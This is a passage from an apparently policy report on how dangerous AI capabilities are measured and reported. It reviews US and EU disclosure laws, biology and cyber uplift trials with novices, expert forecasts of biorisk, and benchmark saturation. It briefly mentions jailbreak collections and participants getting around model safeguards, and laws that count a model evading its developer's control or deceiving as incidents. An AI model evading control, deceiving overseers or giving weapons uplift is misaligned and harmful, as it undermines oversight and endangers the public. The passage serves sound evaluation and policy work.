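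The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information in all these categories, including collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The companies are well placed to use this information because a jailbreak that works on one chatbot often works on another. But a company that learns of a rival's dangerous capability can't warn hospitals or strengthen border controls, and it may decide that it should catch up.

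| | Who receives the information | What they receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the UK institute | Government testers | Access to models and safeguards before or after release | Find weaknesses, advise the company, inform other officials |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Weaknesses, threats and capabilities of concern | Repair their own models and improve their safeguards |
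| Proposed US clearinghouse | A coordinating agency, then the agencies responsible for a response | Evidence of dual-use capabilities from many finders | Spot patterns across companies and organise a defence |

Neither existing channel does all of the clearinghouse's work. The testing bodies examine in depth the models that companies choose to show them, but no other agency has a duty under these arrangements to act on the findings. The forum itself called in its 2026 brief for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing.

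### What the law requires

Several new laws make parts of this mandatory, though they mostly require public summaries rather than confidential detail. The table shows the laws as they stood in early October 2026. The three American laws apply to very large models and place most of the duties below on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | Status | What the public gets | What the developer may leave out | What the government gets | Who sees the full version |
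|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The framework and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Trade secrets; details that would harm the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents | Nobody outside the company as a matter of routine |
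| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Nobody outside the company as a matter of routine |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | An independent auditor |

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to the confidential model. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies report in full to the AI Office and publish less. The European Commission notes that this chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A separate transparency chapter covers ordinary technical documentation, which companies must give the AI Office on request but are only encouraged to publish,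 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains its capability thresholds and how it tests for them. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to change a threshold without public notice. Before or when it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

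A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. But the act gives no official a regular right to read that text, so the state cannot easily check whether a passage marked "public safety" would have been dangerous or merely embarrassing.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models. These summaries cover dangers such as a model evading its developer's control, and are not mainly about misuse by customers. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis.

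The duty to report incidents doesn't cover dangerous capabilities found in testing. In California, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of model parameters or a loss of control that hurts someone, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A company that discovers in testing that its unreleased model could help someone make a weapon has not had an incident under this definition, so it need not tell the state privately. Officials may first read about the capability in the public summary on release day.

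New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, is very similar but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also allows the new state office to share summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, while California's sharing rule mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries. The New York office may also consider further reporting requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

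An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was closer to confidential reporting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it required developers to show unredacted safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and attorney general. It also required a yearly independent audit. The final text includes neither requirement.

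Illinois kept the audit, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies as the main difference between the three laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, the auditor must see the unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer can't pay the auditor based on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

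The state receives a redacted audit report, even if its attorney general asks for a copy. From 2028, the private auditor will therefore know more about these documents than the officials who enforce the law. The audit also checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. An auditor could find that a company had followed its testing procedure without asking whether the test was any good.

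### Silence that suits both sides

One risk of confidential reporting is that it can let a company avoid bad publicity and let an agency ignore a warning without having to explain why. Outsiders can't tell from the public account of the NNSA's work whether the agency was careful and the company responsible, or whether there was a serious finding that neither wanted to discuss.

Secret arrangements are hard to criticise in detail. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full text of the forum's agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it. The commenter still thinks such a body could be useful, because companies may agree to show one another work that they would not publish.

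Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. The rules can be public even when the material isn't, as with gated access to biological tools. Aspen Digital recommends making the rules public for early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, too. A government could publish which findings companies must report, how quickly, and to whom. Each year it could add how many reports it received and how many led to action. California, New York and Illinois will publish anonymised summaries of incidents or send them to their legislatures, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. They could do the same for dangerous capabilities.

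Employees offer another check. California bars developers from punishing staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. A company that understated such a danger in its summary to officials would therefore have to rely on the people who ran the tests to stay silent. The fines deter less, because California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

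Confidential reporting does not help if officials read an honest report and do nothing. An opinion article in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, argues that institutions repeatedly discount warnings because acting before the danger is certain looks costly or alarmist. It proposes an early-warning mechanism that combines weak signals, but officials find early warnings the easiest to put off.

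Confidential reporting also works only if five steps succeed. Somebody must notice the capability, report it, recognise its importance, send the report to the right agency and get that agency to respond in time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. Publication offers ways round a failed step, because a journalist, a legislator or a worried engineer can take the matter up.

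The choice can be put as a rough inequality. Let $B$ be the harm that official action would prevent, $g_c$ the chance that officials act after a confidential report, $g_p$ the chance that they act if the finding is public, and $H$ the extra harm that publication causes. Confidentiality is better when

$$H > (g_p - g_c)\,B$$

If publicity would raise the chance of action from 60% to 80%, and action would prevent 100 units of harm, then publication is justified as long as the extra harm it causes, $H$, is less than 20 units. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the inequality shows what the disagreement is about. For a detailed finding about nuclear weapons, $H$ is large and a specialist agency is already responsible, so the case for confidentiality is strong. $H$ is small for a general rise in cyber ability, and publicity also lets thousands of companies improve their own defences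 without waiting for an official, which the inequality doesn't count.

Making the level public strengthens the case for confidential reporting because it raises $g_c$. Once voters know that a model has reached "Critical", they can ask what the responsible agency has done, even though they can't read the report. Where that isn't enough, a deadline could help. Some researchers who find software flaws give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. Publishing a weapons finding that way would be reckless, but if the agency hasn't responded by the deadline, the clearinghouse could send the report to a legislative committee that can handle secrets.

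## Do capability scores tell us about the risk of misuse?

Supporters of the four views disagree about who should see a rising score on a test of dangerous ability, but they all assume that the score matters for public safety. Sceptics doubt that it matters much. A person who wants to cause mass harm needs a motive, materials, practical skill and a long run of successful steps, and an AI system that answers written questions well may help with only one of these. If the sceptics are right, a government that acts on the scores could restrict useful research because of a danger that has hardly changed.

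### The whole chain

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on biological weapons and concluded that it did not support the popular alarm. They wanted researchers to use *whole-chain analysis*, which examines how AI affects every stage of an attack, including access to materials, equipment and trained people, instead of testing only what a model knows. Finding information is usually an early stage, and an attacker must still complete the later ones to cause harm.

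Suppose a harmful project has four steps, and someone attempting it has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all four is $0.5^4 = 6.25\%$. If an AI system raises the chance on the first step to 90%, the overall chance rises to $0.9 \times 0.5^3 = 11.25\%$. If a second system raises the chance on all four steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. A benchmark that covered only the first step would give both systems the same score, although success is nearly six times as likely with the second.

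The gain from improving one step from $p$ to $p'$ is

$$(p' - p) \times (\text{product of the chances on the other steps})$$

so it depends on numbers that the benchmark doesn't measure. Here is the same improvement on one step, from 50% to 90%, with three different assumptions about the other three:

| Chance on each of the other steps | Total before | Total after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
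| 10% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 11.25% | 5 |
| 90% | 36% | 66% | 29 |

The AI system multiplies the chance of success by 1.8 in every row, but for a given number of attempts, the extra harm depends on the last column.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* acknowledges that no capability test, safeguard test or uplift study directly measures biological risk. The Initiative and Concordia AI convened the group in 2026, with evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States and technical advice from SecureBio. The acknowledgement is a significant concession, because Concordia and SecureBio both publish indices. To infer a change in risk from a score, an evaluator would have to specify the attacker, the setting and the route to harm, and then show that the measured ability removes or weakens an obstacle on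 that route.

The four-step example favours the sceptics too much in some ways, though. It allows only one attempt at each step. Somebody who can make two attempts has a 75% chance of completing each step, and therefore about a 32% chance of completing the project without any AI. The example also treats a gain on one step as isolated. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, so a system that has improved on one test has probably improved at other things too. More people may also try if more of them think they could succeed.

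### Plans and protocols on paper

When Peppin and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence from studies with human participants. In one early exercise, small groups of students questioned chatbots about biological attacks, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's 2024 red-team study made that comparison. Its 45 participants, who had varying experience with biology and language models, worked in groups randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Each group planned an attack, and the plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar comparison using GPT-4, with 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift.

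These studies were too small to show that AI made no difference, and they tested models that are now several generations old. But they supported Peppin and colleagues' claim at the time that no study comparing AI with the internet had found a significant gain in planning or access to information.

Later results have made that claim out of date. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. It also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores made sense.

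An odds ratio of 4.7 multiplies the odds of success by 4.7, not the number of people who succeed. If a share $p$ of people succeed, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. If 20 people in 100 could write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, their odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to 54 people in 100, an uplift of 34 percentage points. If only 2 in 100 could do it with the internet alone, the same odds ratio gives about 9 in 100, an uplift of 7 points. Using a result like this in a chain of probabilities therefore requires the success rates as well as the ratio.

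*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer effect on a wider range of written and computer tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken.

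The small first group is a weakness, since ten people answered most of the question sets. But the effect is large. AI now helps beginners a great deal with written biology tasks, so Peppin and colleagues' reading of the evidence on such tasks no longer holds. Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

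### Novices in a laboratory

Peppin and colleagues also said they knew of no study that connected access to information with the later stages of an attack, and such studies took longer to appear. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a harmless procedure, half of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group tended to do better, but ten people are too few to show much.

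*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know who had used AI.

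AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result surprised nearly everyone who had made a prediction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The virologists' forecasts, 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the actual result.

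Low success rates in both groups also make the result less informative than a trial of 153 people might suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial therefore refutes the forecast that a quarter of AI-assisted novices would succeed, but it can't rule out the forecasters' belief that AI would roughly double the rate.

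Other measures tended to favour the AI group. Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks. In one of them, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a difference that is statistically significant on its own. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and the chance of at least one result this strong arising by luck is about 10% if the tests are independent. When they pooled the data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher with AI for 21 of them.

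Mid-2025 models seem to have given beginners modest help with the early stages and little or no help in reaching the end. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so finishing the tasks would not have shown that they could do the whole project alone. On this evidence, Peppin and colleagues' main argument has held up better than their factual claims about written work.

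Internal laboratory studies at the UK AI Security Institute suggest a different result. Novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success. The two results are hard to compare because the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave no figures for its studies. The heavier users may also have succeeded because they were more determined.

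As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. The closest substitute is a written exercise in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans, including the best ones, was fully viable.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

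Several of the same models were available in Zhang and colleagues' study and in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other found no detectable gain. Differences in the tasks and in how people used the models must account for most of the gap.

Some laboratory knowledge is hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A beginner may learn more from watching somebody use the equipment than from reading an accurate description.

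Beginners also have trouble telling good advice from bad. Benchmark questions are written in experts' language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. On one of the laboratory tasks, the models often got specifics wrong. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. By the last week, people with AI thought less of the models' help than they had in the second week, while people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

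Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models. An index built from benchmarks measures the model alone, so it will overstate what a beginner can do with the model's help, even on written tasks.

This loss may shrink, because people who have worked with chatbots for years might do better than the AI users in the laboratory trial, who had only four hours of general training in using AI. Four in ten of those users never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. More training might not help much, however, because those who used the models most did no better than the rest on the one task Hong and colleagues could analyse this way.

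Writing a feasible protocol can also be easier than completing the laboratory task. A protocol is feasible if a competent person could follow it, but the task succeeds only if the participant carries out every step correctly. If AI raises someone's chance of doing each of ten small steps correctly from 80% to 85%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 20%. A trial would need several hundred people to detect that increase reliably, even though AI would have given each person useful help at every step.

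### The same question for cyberattacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute and run at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from beginning to end, and half of them could use AI models from 2025. For most skill levels and attacks, the differences in completion between the two groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

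As in the biology trial, AI helped people get started more than it helped them finish. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical experience. Half of the AI users had requests refused, and 40% of those users had to ask at least three more times, so the results apply to products with their safeguards on, whereas the biology trial tested models with the safety classifiers off.

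The whole-chain argument is weaker for cyberattacks because the work happens on computers, so an AI system can do more of it without a skilled person. A trial that measures how much AI helps people would not detect a system that can work without them. The models in this trial also predate the large gains that led OpenAI to designate GPT-6 Astra as "Critical".

### From test scores to forecasts

No trial covers the whole chain, so some researchers have asked experts to judge the parts that trials miss. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain levels of ability. The median expert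 estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

The forecasts don't justify a public index that shows a fivefold rise in risk when a model matches a team of virologists. An expert who hears of such a result will also infer that AI has advanced quickly in general, and will raise the estimate partly for that reason. The forecast therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ability being tested. The experts were also imagining several new abilities at once, so the 1.5% can't be attributed to any single score.

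Parry and colleagues' survey gives another reason for caution. When they questioned their 77 forecasters, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts had given without assuming any new abilities. The comparison is loose because the surveys used different panels and slightly different definitions, and because outscoring most individuals is not the same as matching a top team. But anyone who had adopted the earlier survey's 1.5% figure when o3 came out would have had a forecast five times the later median.

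Those forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. Their definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, so even a perfect forecast would not have isolated the risk of misuse.

Forecasts are more useful for identifying in advance which results should change people's minds. After seeing the laboratory results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters what their estimate would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it. The median rose to 0.7%. An index-builder could publish forecasts like this next to a trial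 result, so that readers know what experts had said the result would mean before anyone saw it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closest to the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues asked for. Righetti, who also helped run the laboratory trial, considers only the case in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people in a group by the share who have the technical ability, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would spread. A final term covers the number of deaths.

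He then supposes that a trial shows AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to complete demanding laboratory work with a virus, and that AI also helps people produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. He estimates that, without new protective measures, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median figures of 0.1% and 0.6%.

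Righetti's 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the bottom of that range equals his central estimate for the present. A minister can't use a model this uncertain to determine the risk, but two people with different estimates can use it to find which assumption they disagree about. It also connects the risk to a laboratory result that someone could obtain, which a benchmark score doesn't do.

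### Waiting for proof

Supporters of capability indices reply that a score is meant as an early warning, and that a government which waits for proof of harm will act too late. Actual outbreaks would be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one would fall only from 97% to 86%, so a decade without such an epidemic would be very weak evidence about whether the risk had increased fivefold.

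Trials produce results sooner than history does, but they are slow compared with AI development. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year, and that companies released four leading models while it was running. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is long enough to run a benchmark but far too short for a trial like this one.

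Safeguards also take months to build. If a company starts work only when a trial shows that beginners have become dangerous with its model's help, it will have a dangerous product without safeguards in the meantime. METR therefore recommends developing safeguards before a trial finds that they are needed, and running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean. This works only if the company can tighten its safeguards after release, so open-weight models need a faster source of warning than a trial.

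The early-warning argument is good, but it applies in fewer cases than its supporters sometimes claim. Biology benchmarks used to help rule out danger, but METR points out that they no longer can, because leading models now beat experts on most of them. The laboratory trial showed that the benchmarks can't establish danger either. Since the scores now trigger a constant warning, they don't help an official decide when to act.

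A warning based on a benchmark score can still justify modest precautions. Stronger safeguards on a model that a company hosts cost some money and inconvenience some biologists, but the company can relax them later. A ban on a whole field of research would be far more expensive and disruptive, and a benchmark score alone doesn't justify one. Governments should require stronger evidence for responses that are more expensive, more disruptive or harder to reverse.

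### A result that would settle the argument

People who have tried to define a worrying trial result have chosen similar figures. Righetti's threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points among science graduates, METR mentions 15 points as a result that would matter for policy, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters roughly doubled their risk estimate for a gain of 20 points. The 2025 trial found a loss of about one point.

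Suppose, then, that a new trial used the best current models with their safeguards off, gave people enough practice to use them well, and made them carry out a harmless stand-in for the whole laboratory project. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 15%, it would be very hard to go on arguing that high scores make no practical difference. The number of people needed in each group, for a 90% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual level of significance, is roughly

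$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_2 = 0.15$, this gives about 184 people in each group, or 368 in all. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. A trial with 368 people would cost less than $5 million even if the cost grew in proportion to the number of people, and METR says most of the costs are fixed.

The sceptics would need a bigger trial to prove their case. If AI makes no difference and 5% succeed in both groups, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to show with the same confidence that the gain is below 5 percentage points. A small trial that finds no effect, like those of 2024, would not settle the argument.

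One trial would also cover only one generation of models, so repeating it as benchmark scores rise would provide better evidence. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect success rates to rise slowly, from 7% of AI users in a 2026 repeat to 11% in 2030. If success rates stay that low while scores keep rising, an index built on those scores does not measure the danger from beginners. If success rates jump to 25%, governments will have had a year or more of warning from the scores and will be able to check how they responded.

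Such trials would reveal little about experienced biologists, who have less to learn from AI but start much closer to being able to do harm. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with them. METR expects such a trial to be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Trials of volunteers also can't show how many people want to cause an epidemic. Both sides will still have to estimate that from intelligence reports and the few attacks on record.

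## Which indicators are still informative?

Most biology benchmarks now give the same alarming result for every leading system, so anyone building an index has to decide which measurements are still worth following. A useful indicator should meet four criteria. It should still distinguish one system from another. It should relate to a real obstacle between people and serious harm, so that a change in the number could reflect a change in what people can do. It should change early enough to allow a response before the harm occurs. And it should be hard for a company to shift the number without changing what it is supposed to track.

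Few indicators pass all four tests. A count of deaths from AI-assisted attacks would track harm very closely, but it would rise too late to serve as a warning. Scores on a textbook biology quiz rise early, but a model with a perfect score may help an attacker no more than a library would.

### How a benchmark runs out of information

Saturation is a matter of degree, and the item response model behind the Epoch method gives a way to measure it. Under that model, one question from a benchmark with slope $\alpha$ gives this much information about a system's capability:

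$$I = \alpha^2\,p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the system's expected score. If capability rises by a small amount, the expected score rises by $\alpha p(1-p)$ times that amount. The score on a single answer varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing $\alpha p(1-p)$ by this standard deviation and squaring the result gives the formula.

In the earlier example, a system with a capability of 2 took three benchmarks, each with a slope of 1. It scored 0.95 on the easiest, which gives only 0.045 units of information per question, and 0.73 and 0.27 on the other two, which give 0.197 each. Information peaks at 0.25 when the score is 0.5 and falls equally on either side, so a test that a system always fails is as uninformative as one that it always passes.

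Progress moves the useful range. Here is the information per question for that system and for a later one with a capability of 4:

| System | Easy benchmark ($D=-1$) | Middle benchmark ($D=1$) | Hard benchmark ($D=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C=2$ | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| $C=4$ | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.197 |

Information adds up across questions, so the standard error of the capability estimate is $1/\sqrt{nI}$ for $n$ similar questions. With 100 questions, the estimate for the first system is accurate to within about 0.9 units either way on the easy benchmark and about 0.4 on the middle one. The easy benchmark would need around 435 questions to match the middle one's precision.

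Guessing wastes information too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives each question a guessing floor $c$, which is $1/k$ for a multiple-choice question with $k$ options and zero for a free response. With a floor, the standard formula becomes

$$I = \alpha^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

When a four-option question has a slope of 1 and a difficulty equal to the system's capability, $p$ is 0.625 and the information is 0.15. The information would be 0.25 if the same question were free-response.

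Beating the experts is important for interpreting an AI system's benchmark score, but it doesn't mean the benchmark is saturated, because the test can still distinguish between systems long afterwards. People sometimes confuse the two. Epoch AI found this apparent mistake in Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models, which described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated when the best score was 43.8%, about as informative as a score can be.

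### RAND's study of dual-use biology benchmarks

A benchmark's average score can also hide individual tasks that are still informative. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) looked for such tasks by combining item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting them. They wanted to know what benchmark data can reveal about the capabilities AI has gained.

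Many tasks are no longer informative, but some at the frontier still distinguish between systems. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

A public chart of overall benchmark scores can hide large gains on the tasks that still separate leading systems. Suppose every leading system solves 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and none solves 10 others, so only the remaining 20 separate them. If last year's best system solved 5 of those 20 and this year's solves 15, the overall score rises from 75% to 85%, which looks like an old trend leveling off. But the score on those 20 tasks has tripled, from 25% to 75%.

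An index-builder who wants to track only the tasks that are still informative needs a rule for finding them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analyses answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, drops any question on which all the models got the same result. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* counts a question as saturated if the three most capable models from the previous six months all answer it correctly. The second rule seems better for an index of dangerous abilities, because the first would keep a question that only weak models fail, even though it provides no information about the systems that officials worry about.

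Saturated questions may still be informative too, because two models that both answer correctly may have reached the answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also tests whether transcripts of correct answers to these questions can predict how a model does on unsaturated ones.

Tracking only live tasks leaves fewer tasks, which makes scores less precise. A score of 75% on 20 tasks, for example, has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Some tasks that the best systems keep failing may also have wrong answers in the key, so the builder should check any that weaker systems solve more often than stronger ones. Ellison and colleagues' link between the difficult tasks and real risk is theoretical. The tasks distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones, but it would take trials with people to show that solving them removes an obstacle to misuse.

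### Quizzes, troubleshooting and agent tasks in biology

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each, and found large improvements. Epoch AI used some of these results in its June 2025 review of the biological tests at eight AI companies. In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on public benchmarks. Two years later they scored clearly above them, and scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the ceiling.

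Companies relied heavily on such benchmarks. By Epoch AI's count, they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were WMDP, a quiz on hazardous knowledge; LAB-Bench, a set of research-assistant tasks; and the Virology Capabilities Test. WMDP and LAB-Bench were already largely saturated.

WMDP's second problem is that many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than anything a person would need to do. Ai2, an American AI research institute, found that WMDP scores correlate more with general reasoning than with safety. A WMDP line on a public dashboard would therefore probably repeat much of what a general index already shows.

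LAB-Bench is more practical, but Epoch AI doubts that all of its tasks relate to a real obstacle. In one part, models must find errors that were inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a person with bad intentions could read the correct version.

Epoch AI thought the Virology Capabilities Test was considerably more informative than either. Its questions are about troubleshooting failed experiments and draw on practical knowledge that SecureBio meant to be impossible to find online, which helps explain why even specialists averaged only 22.1%. In the version that requires identifying every correct statement, random guessing would succeed only about 3% of the time on a question with five statements.

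By 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on the test's 322 questions, level with teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The test still has room to measure further progress, but it's less useful for ranking the current leading models, since a six-point gap on 322 questions could be chance.

The larger weakness is that a model's score alone is a poor guide to how well a novice will do with its help. Novices using AI scored 28% on the same test, about half what the models scored alone. As Cai points out, the test also covers only single-turn conversations, in which the model answers once from a complete description of the problem. A beginner in a laboratory gives incomplete descriptions and has to ask again.

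Chemistry has had fewer tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre (recently renamed CAISSI). Roughly 30 models got about half the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%. Scale AI keeps the data private, which makes the score harder to game. The models answered most of the questions even when they recognised them as dual-use, and their refusal rate did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. A rising DualChem score would therefore mostly reflect greater ability rather than fewer refusals.

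*Agent tasks* test more than questions do, because the AI system has to use software and produce something that works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for eight models on three such tasks in biology. Two were fairly routine, in sequence design and laboratory automation, and the third was more sensitive. Biologists with programming experience attempted the same tasks and had up to five hours for each.

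| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' scores | Models that refused at least 90% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | None |
| Laboratory automation | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |
| Sensitive task | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models) | Four |

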